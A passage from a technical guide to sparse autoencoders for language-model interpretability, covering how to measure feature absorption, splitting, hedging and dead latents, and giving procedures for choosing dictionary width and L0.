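Suppose that component is 10. Four invented cases show how the two tests differ:

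| Main latent adds | Other latents add | SAEBench score | Counted by the ablation test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, from one latent | 1.0 | Yes, if the model uses it |
| 6 | 4, from one latent | 0.4 | No, the main latent fires |
| 0 | 2.5 each, from four latents | 1.0 | No, if their effects are similar |
| 8 | 0.05 each, from forty latents | 0.2 | No, the main latent fires |

The last row shows a weakness of the SAEBench score. Its default settings set no minimum similarity to the probe, no minimum contribution, and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. The score ignores negative contributions, so small chance overlaps add up instead of cancelling out.

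SAEBench also yields a stricter figure. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes it as a "full absorption" rate, the share of a letter's words that meet the conditions for complete absorption. The two figures can disagree sharply. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared a Gemma Scope dictionary with one they had trained on a copy of Gemma 2 2B with half its weights removed:

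| Dictionary | Average absorption score | Full absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Trained on the reduced model | 0.355 | 0.001 |

The second dictionary's average absorption score is more than three times worse, but its full absorption rate is a hundred times better. Its main latents probably keep firing while other latents supply part of the direction. The full absorption rate matters more for a monitor that only checks whether a latent fires. If the monitor also uses how strongly the latent fires, the average score matters too. SAEBench plots one minus the absorption score, so higher is better on its charts.

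With their score, Karvonen and colleagues confirmed that absorption falls as L0 rises and generally gets worse with width. They also found more absorption in ReLU dictionaries than in any other design they tested, but the choice of score can reverse such a ranking. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues applied the 40% criterion to dictionaries from the same collection, they found absorption rates, averaged over letters, of at most 7.8% in the ReLU dictionaries and up to 32% in the TopK ones.

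### What each test misses

The ablation test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer, so changing the activation at the word has little effect after that. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in the later layers, but their test can't detect it there. The SAEBench version works at every layer but doesn't provide causal evidence, because a latent might write the letter's direction without the model using it.

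Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after inspecting examples. They report that the results would be similar with a required lead from 0.5 to 3.0 and a minimum cosine from 0 to 0.05. The cosine threshold is only a first filter, since 0.025 is barely above what chance produces. They regard their rate as an underestimate because it leaves out partial and shared absorption.

Both tests assume that the model represents spelling well. Karvonen and colleagues saw quite different patterns in the much smaller Pythia-160M and suspect that it represents such concepts too weakly. The amount of noise in the scores is also unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited other parts of SAEBench but left out absorption, on the grounds that the metric diagnoses one specific failure.

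### Tests on other concepts

Most work in 2025 and 2026 still measures absorption with first letters. A method that needs no probe would be easier to apply to other concepts, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found one that works well on their data. It counts a token as absorbed if no main latent fires but some other latent does, and at least half of the tokens that other latent fires on belong to the concept. Across the TopK dictionaries, the share of tokens counted as absorbed correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. The correlation rose to 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without a probe, by comparing each latent's average value on tokens that start with the letter and tokens that don't.

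The same researchers looked at 16 word lists, such as weekdays and months, which had their own latents. In 60% of cases, these latents didn't lie within the latent for the wider group, such as "time", compared with 13% for random subsets of the group. This resembles absorption but doesn't establish it, because the general latents usually still fired on most of the special cases.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, studied image models without using labels. They used 500,000 images to find pairs of latents in which one (the parent) nearly always fires when the other (the child) does. On another 500,000 images, they measured how often the parent fired with the child and whether their strengths agreed. The parent was often weakened when the child fired strongly. But this method can't measure full absorption, because a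 parent that never fired with its child would not have been paired with it.

None of these studies measured absorption for deception or any other safety concept, so anyone who relies on a latent for such a concept has to run the test themselves.

### A checklist for a concept of one's own

1. Label about 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing, with the concept present in at least a fifth of them. These are the numbers SAEBench uses for its probes on topics such as professions and sentiment.
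2. List the special cases you can think of, and make sure the test set has at least 30 examples of each.
3. Train a linear probe on the model's activations. If it performs poorly, try another layer or stop, because a latent can't be blamed for missing what the activation doesn't contain.
4. Choose the main latents on the training data, adding a second or third only if it clearly raises the F1 score. If the result is still below about 0.4, report that the dictionary has no latent for the concept.
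5. Measure recall separately for each special case, on the test examples that the probe gets right. To allow for partial absorption, use the threshold at which the latent will trigger an alarm in practice.
6. For the misses, list the other latents that fire and calculate their contributions along the probe direction. One that supplies 40% or more is a strong candidate for absorption.
7. If the model's answer depends on the concept, ablate the candidate, then repeat the ablation with the probe direction removed from it.
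8. Report the width, the L0, the thresholds and the latent's precision together with the absorption rate.

Suppose a test set of 1,000 contains 200 examples of the concept. If the latent fires on 160 of them, its recall is 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. That is accurate enough for the overall figure, but the set is too small to measure recall well on special cases, because one that makes up 5% of the concept would appear only about ten times. If the latent fires on none of 30 examples of a special case, one can be about 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 10% of such cases. For a special case that makes up 1% of the concept, finding 30 examples would take about 3,000 positive examples, so searching for them deliberately takes much less work. The list of misses from step 6 is the best source of special cases nobody has thought of.

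## Choosing width and sparsity: splitting, composition and hedging

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its width and its L0. Absorption gets worse with width and eases as L0 rises, so a narrow dictionary with a high L0 might look like the answer. But narrow dictionaries mix concepts together, and at a high L0 latents fire far too often. Every change to either setting reduces some failures and aggravates others:

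| Change | Tends to improve | Tends to worsen |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Reconstruction, coverage of rare concepts, hedging | Absorption, splitting, composition, agreement between training runs |
| Lower L0 | Precision of latents, agreement between TopK runs | Absorption, splitting, mixing of correlated features |

Using fewer latents has the opposite effects. Raising L0 reverses the effects in the second row at first, but if L0 goes too high, latents start to mix features again.

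### Splitting in wide dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first described splitting in 2023. One of their small dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for encoded ASCII characters.

The sparsity penalty rewards splitting at any width. As in the absorption example, one latent pointing straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two latents that add up to it, and reconstructs it just as accurately. Dorrell uses this argument to show that splitting has no natural stopping point. If the number of latents is unlimited, the best dictionary has one for every distinct direction in which the activations lie, measured from the decoder's offset. Only activations very close to the offset need no latent, and a heavier penalty enlarges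 that region.

A small experiment suggests that splitting can stop when the data are simple enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs for a network of 64 hidden neurons that solved three small logic tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the feature count levelled off if the L1 penalty's weight was at least 0.1. At 0.01 the count kept growing, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. Text is far more varied than three logic tasks, so this is weak evidence that a language model's dictionary would also level off.

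### The k-sparse probe test

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues measure splitting with a k-sparse probe. Each extra latent that raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03 counts as another piece of the concept. The same rule selects the main latents in their ablation test.

Their clearest example is the letter L in a layer 0 Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L, such as "Louise". The F1 score for L jumped when the probe could use two latents instead of one, while the score for N, which had not split, barely changed. Real splits typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.03 after inspecting such cases. Letters split across more latents in dictionaries with a lower L0.

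The test works for coarse splits and fails for fine ones. Suppose a concept divides equally among N latents that never overlap and never fire wrongly. The F1 score of the first k latents is then 2k/(N + k), which gives:

| Pieces | F1 with one latent | F1 with two latents | Pieces the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |

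When a concept is split into 100 pieces, the second latent adds only 0.02 to the F1 score, so the test stops at once and reports no splitting. A dictionary that lacks the concept gives the same result. Plotting the F1 score for k up to 100 or more helps to distinguish the two cases, because the score keeps rising if the concept is finely split. Some of that rise can be spurious, though, since a probe with many inputs can piece a concept together from latents that have little to do with it.

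### When splitting does harm

Chanin and colleagues don't consider the split of "starts with L" into two latents a problem. Both latents are easy to recognize, and a user who wants the whole feature can combine them. For some purposes, separate latents may be more useful.

Splitting loses the general concept when nobody can list all the pieces. If a "dog" latent splits into latents for a hundred breeds, a monitor for dogs needs all hundred, and it will miss any breed without a latent. An auditor who finds the labrador latent has no reason to suspect that it is part of a split dog concept. Splitting also complicates circuit tracing, because one general step in the model's computation shows up as many narrow ones.

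Dorrell treats absorption as a variant of the same process. The "dog" latent remains, but it now represents only dogs that don't belong to a breed with its own latent. This can be more misleading than a complete split, because a latent that still fires on many dogs looks like a general "dog" latent.

### Which latents in a larger dictionary are new

A wider dictionary captures new information as well as splitting existing latents into finer ones. Anthropic's larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE stitching, a method for distinguishing new information from finer divisions of what a smaller dictionary already captures.

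Researchers trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent and, instead of adding it, use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

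Trying every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, a latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

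Inserting all 657 novel latents into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The complete larger SAE has an error 18% lower than the smaller one, so new information accounts for roughly half of the gain from doubling the width. The share of latents counted as novel depends on the threshold, and for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, 0.4 separated the groups better than 0.7.

The gains shrink as dictionaries grow. The first doubling reduced the error from 2.72 to 2.22, but the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14. A single latent's accuracy as a classifier did not improve steadily with width, and the best width varied across eight labelled datasets.

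### Composition and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents in the larger SAE closely resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that training had merged concepts. If wider dictionaries only split latents, each reconstruction latent would come from a single latent in the smaller SAE.

If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them for a red triangle, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The second dictionary halves the L0 for coloured shapes and lowers the L1 penalty. Absorption usually requires one concept to imply the other, but composition doesn't. Composition is mainly a risk in wide dictionaries because it requires many latents. Twenty colours and twenty shapes need 40 latents if they stay separate and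 400 if they merge.

A search for "red" in the merged dictionary would return "red triangle", "red square" and "red circle", which would look like splitting. Someone who looked only at the "red triangle" latent might wrongly conclude that the model treats red triangles as a unit, and the latent's precision and sensible label would not reveal the error.

To look for merged concepts in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE expressed each of 49,152 GPT-2 latents as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

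GPT-4o-mini could use the parts to pick the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so the wide dictionary's latents seem to be partly combinations of a narrow dictionary's latents.

It is less clear how much of this is due to training. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its decomposition left out part of the "Einstein" latent. The model could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany. A latent can therefore have an interpretable decomposition whether it wrongly merges several features or correctly represents one.

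### Do separate training runs agree?

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs to maximize their total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

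Two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Some of these had clear, accurate explanations, so a single training run probably misses some interpretable concepts.

Earlier results were much more favourable. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that training was robust to two random seeds, although the seed determined both the training text and the starting weights. Those dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty rather than TopK, and both differences raised agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Agreement also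 rose with longer training and fell as they raised k.

A much larger comparison measured how often each individual latent recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and repeated the exercise for other designs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These are some of their results for dictionaries with about 16,000 latents:

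| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

With TopK at k = 64, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations more often mentioned word fragments. This makes their instability somewhat less worrying for general use, but a safety-relevant concept may well be rare too.

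In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m at different values of k, with three seeds each. About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only about 3% at k = 256. The k = 256 setting is extreme, since the activations have only 512 dimensions and most of the latents rarely or never fired.

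They also built a classifier that estimates a latent's stability from a single run. It uses six statistics, such as how often the latent fires and how similar its direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranks them correctly about 87% of the time. Similarity to neighbours was the best single predictor. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

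Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that the Gemma Scope dictionaries all started from the same random seed, so agreement among these dictionaries is not a test of this kind.

### Is there a single correct dictionary?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units, and they advise choosing the width that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, and on this view two SAEs can divide them differently without either being wrong.

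The geometry of the unstable latents gives this view some support. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents differ from run to run but occupy nearly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space. A plane, for example, has no natural pair of axes, so two SAEs might learn different ones. This could happen with the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week.

The rival view is that a correct dictionary exists but training with current objectives fails to find it. This can happen in toy models, where the true features are known. Gerasimov and colleagues built one with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 features had true directions, so in this case the instability did reflect a failure to find them.

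In another experiment, the researchers pooled latents from several training runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, which shows that dictionaries from single training runs can be improved.

However, agreement between runs does not prove that a latent is correct, because every run can make the same mistake. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had the most stable latents in the table, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al.) found absorption in such dictionaries too.

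A mixed answer fits the evidence best. About half of the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment recur in nearly every run, and this stable group nearly disappears when the same procedure is run on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the recurring latents must reflect something the model has learned. For the rest, no available test can distinguish a region without preferred directions from one whose directions the SAE has missed.

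### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Since wide dictionaries split and merge concepts, a narrow one might seem safer. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues show what goes wrong there, using an SAE with a single latent and two features at right angles. Feature 1 occurs in 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how feature 2 depends on it:

| Relation between the features | What the single latent learns |
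|---|---|
| Independent | Feature 1 alone |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Feature 2 is more likely with feature 1 | The same kind of mixture, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Feature 2 is less likely with feature 1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

Even in the independent case, the SAE made a small error by including 0.2 of feature 2 in the decoder's offset, which it adds to every reconstruction. That 0.2 equals the share of inputs in which feature 2 occurs. With a second latent, the SAE learned both of the correlated features correctly, so its earlier failure on them came from having too few latents.

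Squared error rewards mixing because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones. In 100 inputs from the nested case, feature 1 (the parent) occurs alone in 20 and together with feature 2 (the child) in 5. These are the same frequencies as in the absorption example. Suppose the latent uses one direction for both encoding and decoding, tilted by an angle θ from the parent towards the child. The total squared error is

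$$E(\theta) = 20\sin^2\theta + 5\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

With no tilt, the latent reconstructs the parent perfectly and leaves out the child 5 times. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 0.5, which is a tilt of about 13 degrees:

| | No tilt | Tilt of 13 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 20 inputs with the parent alone | 0 | 1.06 |
| Error on 5 inputs with both | 5 | 2.76 |
| Total error | 5 | 3.82 |
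| Number of firings | 25 | 25 |

At this angle, the direction contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, close to the quarter that the researchers observed. Some tilt is always better than none, however rare the child is, because at small angles the harm on parent-only inputs grows with the square of the angle, while the benefit on the shared inputs grows in proportion to the angle. A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the latent fires on the same 25 inputs either way.

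Dorrell reaches the same conclusion for dictionaries of any size. If "labrador" has no latent of its own and never occurs without "dog", an optimal dictionary has to include some of the labrador direction in its dog latent.

### The hedging degree

In a language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues measure hedging indirectly. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, then giving that feature its own latent should pull the part back out. Their procedure has four steps:

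1. Train an SAE, then make a copy and add 64 new latents to it.
2. Continue training both versions on the same text.
3. For each original latent, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions, and measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents.
4. Subtract the amount that would lie in the space of 64 random directions, and average over all the original latents.

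The result is the hedging degree, and a value above zero indicates hedging. The measure uses the decoder because a new child latent can also cause absorption, which changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, the hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as width increased but never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs, probably because an L1 penalty discourages some mixing of positively correlated features. A very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though by much less than a small width did.

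Part of the drop in hedging at larger widths may come from the measure itself. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most original latents in the larger dictionary are unrelated to any of the new ones, which lowers the average even if the related latents hedge heavily. The measure also rose with the number of latents added, up to about 250. It is therefore better for comparing dictionaries of the same width than for deciding how wide a dictionary needs to be.

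In one case study, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The original latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. The "rel" latent had been representing part of this special case, which had no latent of its own.

Hedging and absorption can both affect a parent and its child, and the number of latents decides which one occurs:

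| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Latents available | Only one of the two features has a latent | Both features have a latent |
| Relation needed | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or something close to it |
| Effect of more width | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Parent's encoder | Gains part of the child | Loses part of the child |
| Parent's decoder | Gains part of the child | Stays on the parent |
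| Effect on a parent detector | Responds too strongly to the child | Misses the child |

Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, pay for it partly with more hedging, because their inner parts are narrow dictionaries.

### The wrong L0 gives the wrong latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with five features that each occurred in 40% of inputs, for an average of two per input. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the correlated one. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part.

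Negative correlations are very common in language. In the researchers' example, a latent for French poetry contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

In a larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, setting the SAE's L0 to 5 damaged every latent. Setting it to 18 also produced mixed latents but left many correct ones. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features (4.88). Comparing reconstruction at equal L0, the usual way to judge a new design, would therefore have ranked the damaged dictionary above the correct one.

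The starting L0 also matters. SAEs whose L0 was lowered to 11 during training learned the correct features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully learned them.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the decoder directions. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more. For a dictionary with h latents and decoder directions d₁ to d_h, they calculate the average overlap over all pairs:

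$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

In the toy model, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 decreased, the overlap stayed fairly low until about 200 and then rose sharply. K-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low.

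The paper acknowledges that, for Gemma 2 2B, this method can rule out an L0 that is much too low but can't identify one best value, because the curve has a long, shallow bottom. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others had become more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. The right value also depends on the width. An SAE with 25 latents for the 50 toy features did best near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once, though it still hedged at that L0.

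Other measurements suggest a lower L0. In *A is for Absorption*, the letter latents in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Agreement between TopK runs also falls as k rises. But spelling is one unusual family of concepts and the 100 tasks cover many, so 200 is probably the better starting point for a general-purpose dictionary of that width. That is not a good reason to reject a dictionary with an L0 of 60 if it has a good latent for the concept being studied.

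### A procedure for choosing width and L0

1. Write down the concepts the dictionary has to detect and how specific they need to be. Prepare labelled examples for each, including its special cases.
2. Train dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, each with an L0 of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400. If 15 runs are too many, start with the middle width. When changing L0 during training, move from high to low.
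3. For each width separately, plot c_dec against L0 and discard the settings where it rises steeply towards the low end. If the curve has no clear bend, keep them all.
4. For each remaining dictionary, measure the precision and recall of the best latent for every concept, then add latents to the probe one at a time. Look at the whole F1 curve as well as for jumps above 0.03.
5. Measure absorption on the special cases. If it is high, try a higher L0 or a smaller width, and check that precision doesn't collapse.
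6. Choose the narrowest dictionary that has a good latent for each concept. Compare it with the next wider one by stitching, and move up only if the novel latents matter for the task.
7. To check for hedging, add 64 latents to the chosen dictionary and continue training it alongside an unchanged copy. Inspect the latents you plan to rely on, because an average over the whole dictionary can hide a large change in one of them.
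8. Train the chosen configuration again with a different seed. Treat a latent with no counterpart above 0.7 as provisional, even if its explanation looks convincing.

The requirements may conflict. For example, a monitor might need both a general latent for "code" and a specific one for "code with a security flaw", and a single dictionary may not have good versions of both. In that case, using two dictionaries of different widths is better than compromising on one, provided that each latent passes its tests in the dictionary it comes from.

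## Finding and reviving dead latents

A dictionary's width overstates its capacity when some of its latents are dead, meaning they never fire. In Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, about two thirds of the latents were dead. Dead latents waste memory and computation, and they leave fewer live latents to represent the same concepts, which makes hedging more likely.

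### How long a latent has to be silent

A latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired over a set number of tokens. The usual window is 10 million, but some researchers use 1 or 2 million. If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

| The latent fires once in | Silent for 1 million tokens | Silent for 2 million | Silent for 10 million |
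|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.005% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 million tokens | 37% | 14% | 0.005% |
| 10 million tokens | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 100 million tokens | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A short window therefore makes many rare latents look dead. Firings also come in bursts. A latent for a rare disease might fire thirty times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens, so long gaps are more common than the formula predicts. Dead counts from different papers are comparable only if the windows and the texts are similar. The simplest check is to record when each latent last fired and count again with a window ten times as long. If the count drops sharply, many of the latents first counted as dead were just rare.

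### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would change the loss. Let z be a latent's value before the ReLU, f its value afterwards, w its encoder direction and d its decoder direction. The gradients of the reconstruction error E are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial f}\,\sigma'(z)\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial d} = 2f\,(\hat{x}-x)$$

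When z is negative, f and the slope σ′(z) are both zero, so neither the encoder direction nor the decoder direction changes. TopK has the same effect on a latent with a positive z that isn't among the k largest. Such a latent can revive only if something else changes, for example if the values of other latents shrink.

A latent that still fires occasionally can decline in the same way. Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates* attributed a large group of latents that almost never fire to the L1 penalty, which lowers a latent's activation each time it fires, even if its direction isn't useful yet. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes a similar cycle in which rarely used latents get fewer updates, become less useful and eventually die.

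### Dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same TopK autoencoder design on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the badly affected models, most latents were dead before the first training step.

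The main cause was a large average activation. If μ is the average, a latent's starting value splits into two parts:

$$z = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The mean of the activations contributes the same amount to a latent's pre-activation on every input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on that entry contributes −10, which the other entries can't offset, so the latent never fires. With a weight of +0.01, it fires on every input.

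Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. With random weights, the constant part varies between latents about γ times as much as the other part varies between inputs. The largest of N normally distributed values lies about C standard deviations above the average, and C is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. A latent is dead if even that largest value can't lift z above zero, which gives

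$$\text{share dead} = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

Here Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a. The share of dead latents is almost zero at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it can't exceed 50%. It also depends on the number of test inputs, and with 10 million it falls to 15% at γ = 5. Under TopK, latents that are positive but never rank among the k largest are also dead. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the total dead share can approach 99%.

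Many SAEs subtract the decoder's offset from the activation before encoding it, so starting that offset at the average activation, or at the similar geometric median, removes the constant part. In ESM3, a protein model, this reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero. Training also moves the offset towards the average, but slowly. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, the offset had moved only 50% to 70% of the way after 2 million steps.

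This matters less for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. But they trained only on the residual stream, at one middle layer of each model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a different problem in the vectors that attention layers add to that stream. Those vectors effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Latents that start in random directions therefore point partly where the activations hardly vary, and the layers with the fewest effective dimensions had the most dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues restricted the starting directions to the dimensions in use and used an optimizer for sparse gradients. Together these changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%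 in a dictionary of a million latents for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Deaths during training

Simon and colleagues found that a high learning rate or a heavy sparsity penalty can kill latents even after a good start. One oversized step can move a latent's encoder so far that no input activates it, and it then gets no gradient to reverse the step. A low L0 adds to the risk because fewer latents receive an update from each token.

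For this reason, many people increase sparsity gradually during training. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, started with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced the number to 360 over the first quarter of training. They were training cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the outputs of a model's MLP (feed-forward) blocks from the blocks' inputs. When they used JumpReLU instead of TopK, many latents died if the sparsity penalty took effect too quickly.

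Latents can also die when feature directions are similar. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial features with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Over 95% of latents died in the TopK SAEs, and about 41% still died in SAEs trained with the paper's own objective. None of these SAEs had a mechanism for reviving latents, so the result is weak evidence about normal TopK setups, which have one.

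### Resampling and ghost gradients

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used resampling, periodically giving dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run for some of their comparison SAEs. Resampling became less effective as dictionaries grew. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) reported that more than half the latents in very large dictionaries could still be dead.

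The same update introduced ghost gradients, which give dead latents a gradient at every training step:

1. Reconstruct the activation as usual and calculate the error vector, x − x̂.
2. Run the SAE again with only the latents that haven't fired for 2 million tokens, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between the two, scale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

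The exponential function is positive and rising everywhere, so even a latent with a very negative z gets a gradient. Anthropic found few or no dead latents when it used ghost gradients, but the method roughly doubled the computation. A month later, it reported that the method had helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. It also found a bug that applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the training loss worse.

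By April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had dropped both methods. In its new setup, the encoder started as a copy of the decoder, and the sparsity penalty rose from zero over the first 5% of training. With this setup, dictionaries of up to a few million latents had fewer than 1% dead over 10 million samples. The 34-million-latent dictionary appeared a month later, so the low rate evidently didn't hold at that scale.

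### The AuxK loss

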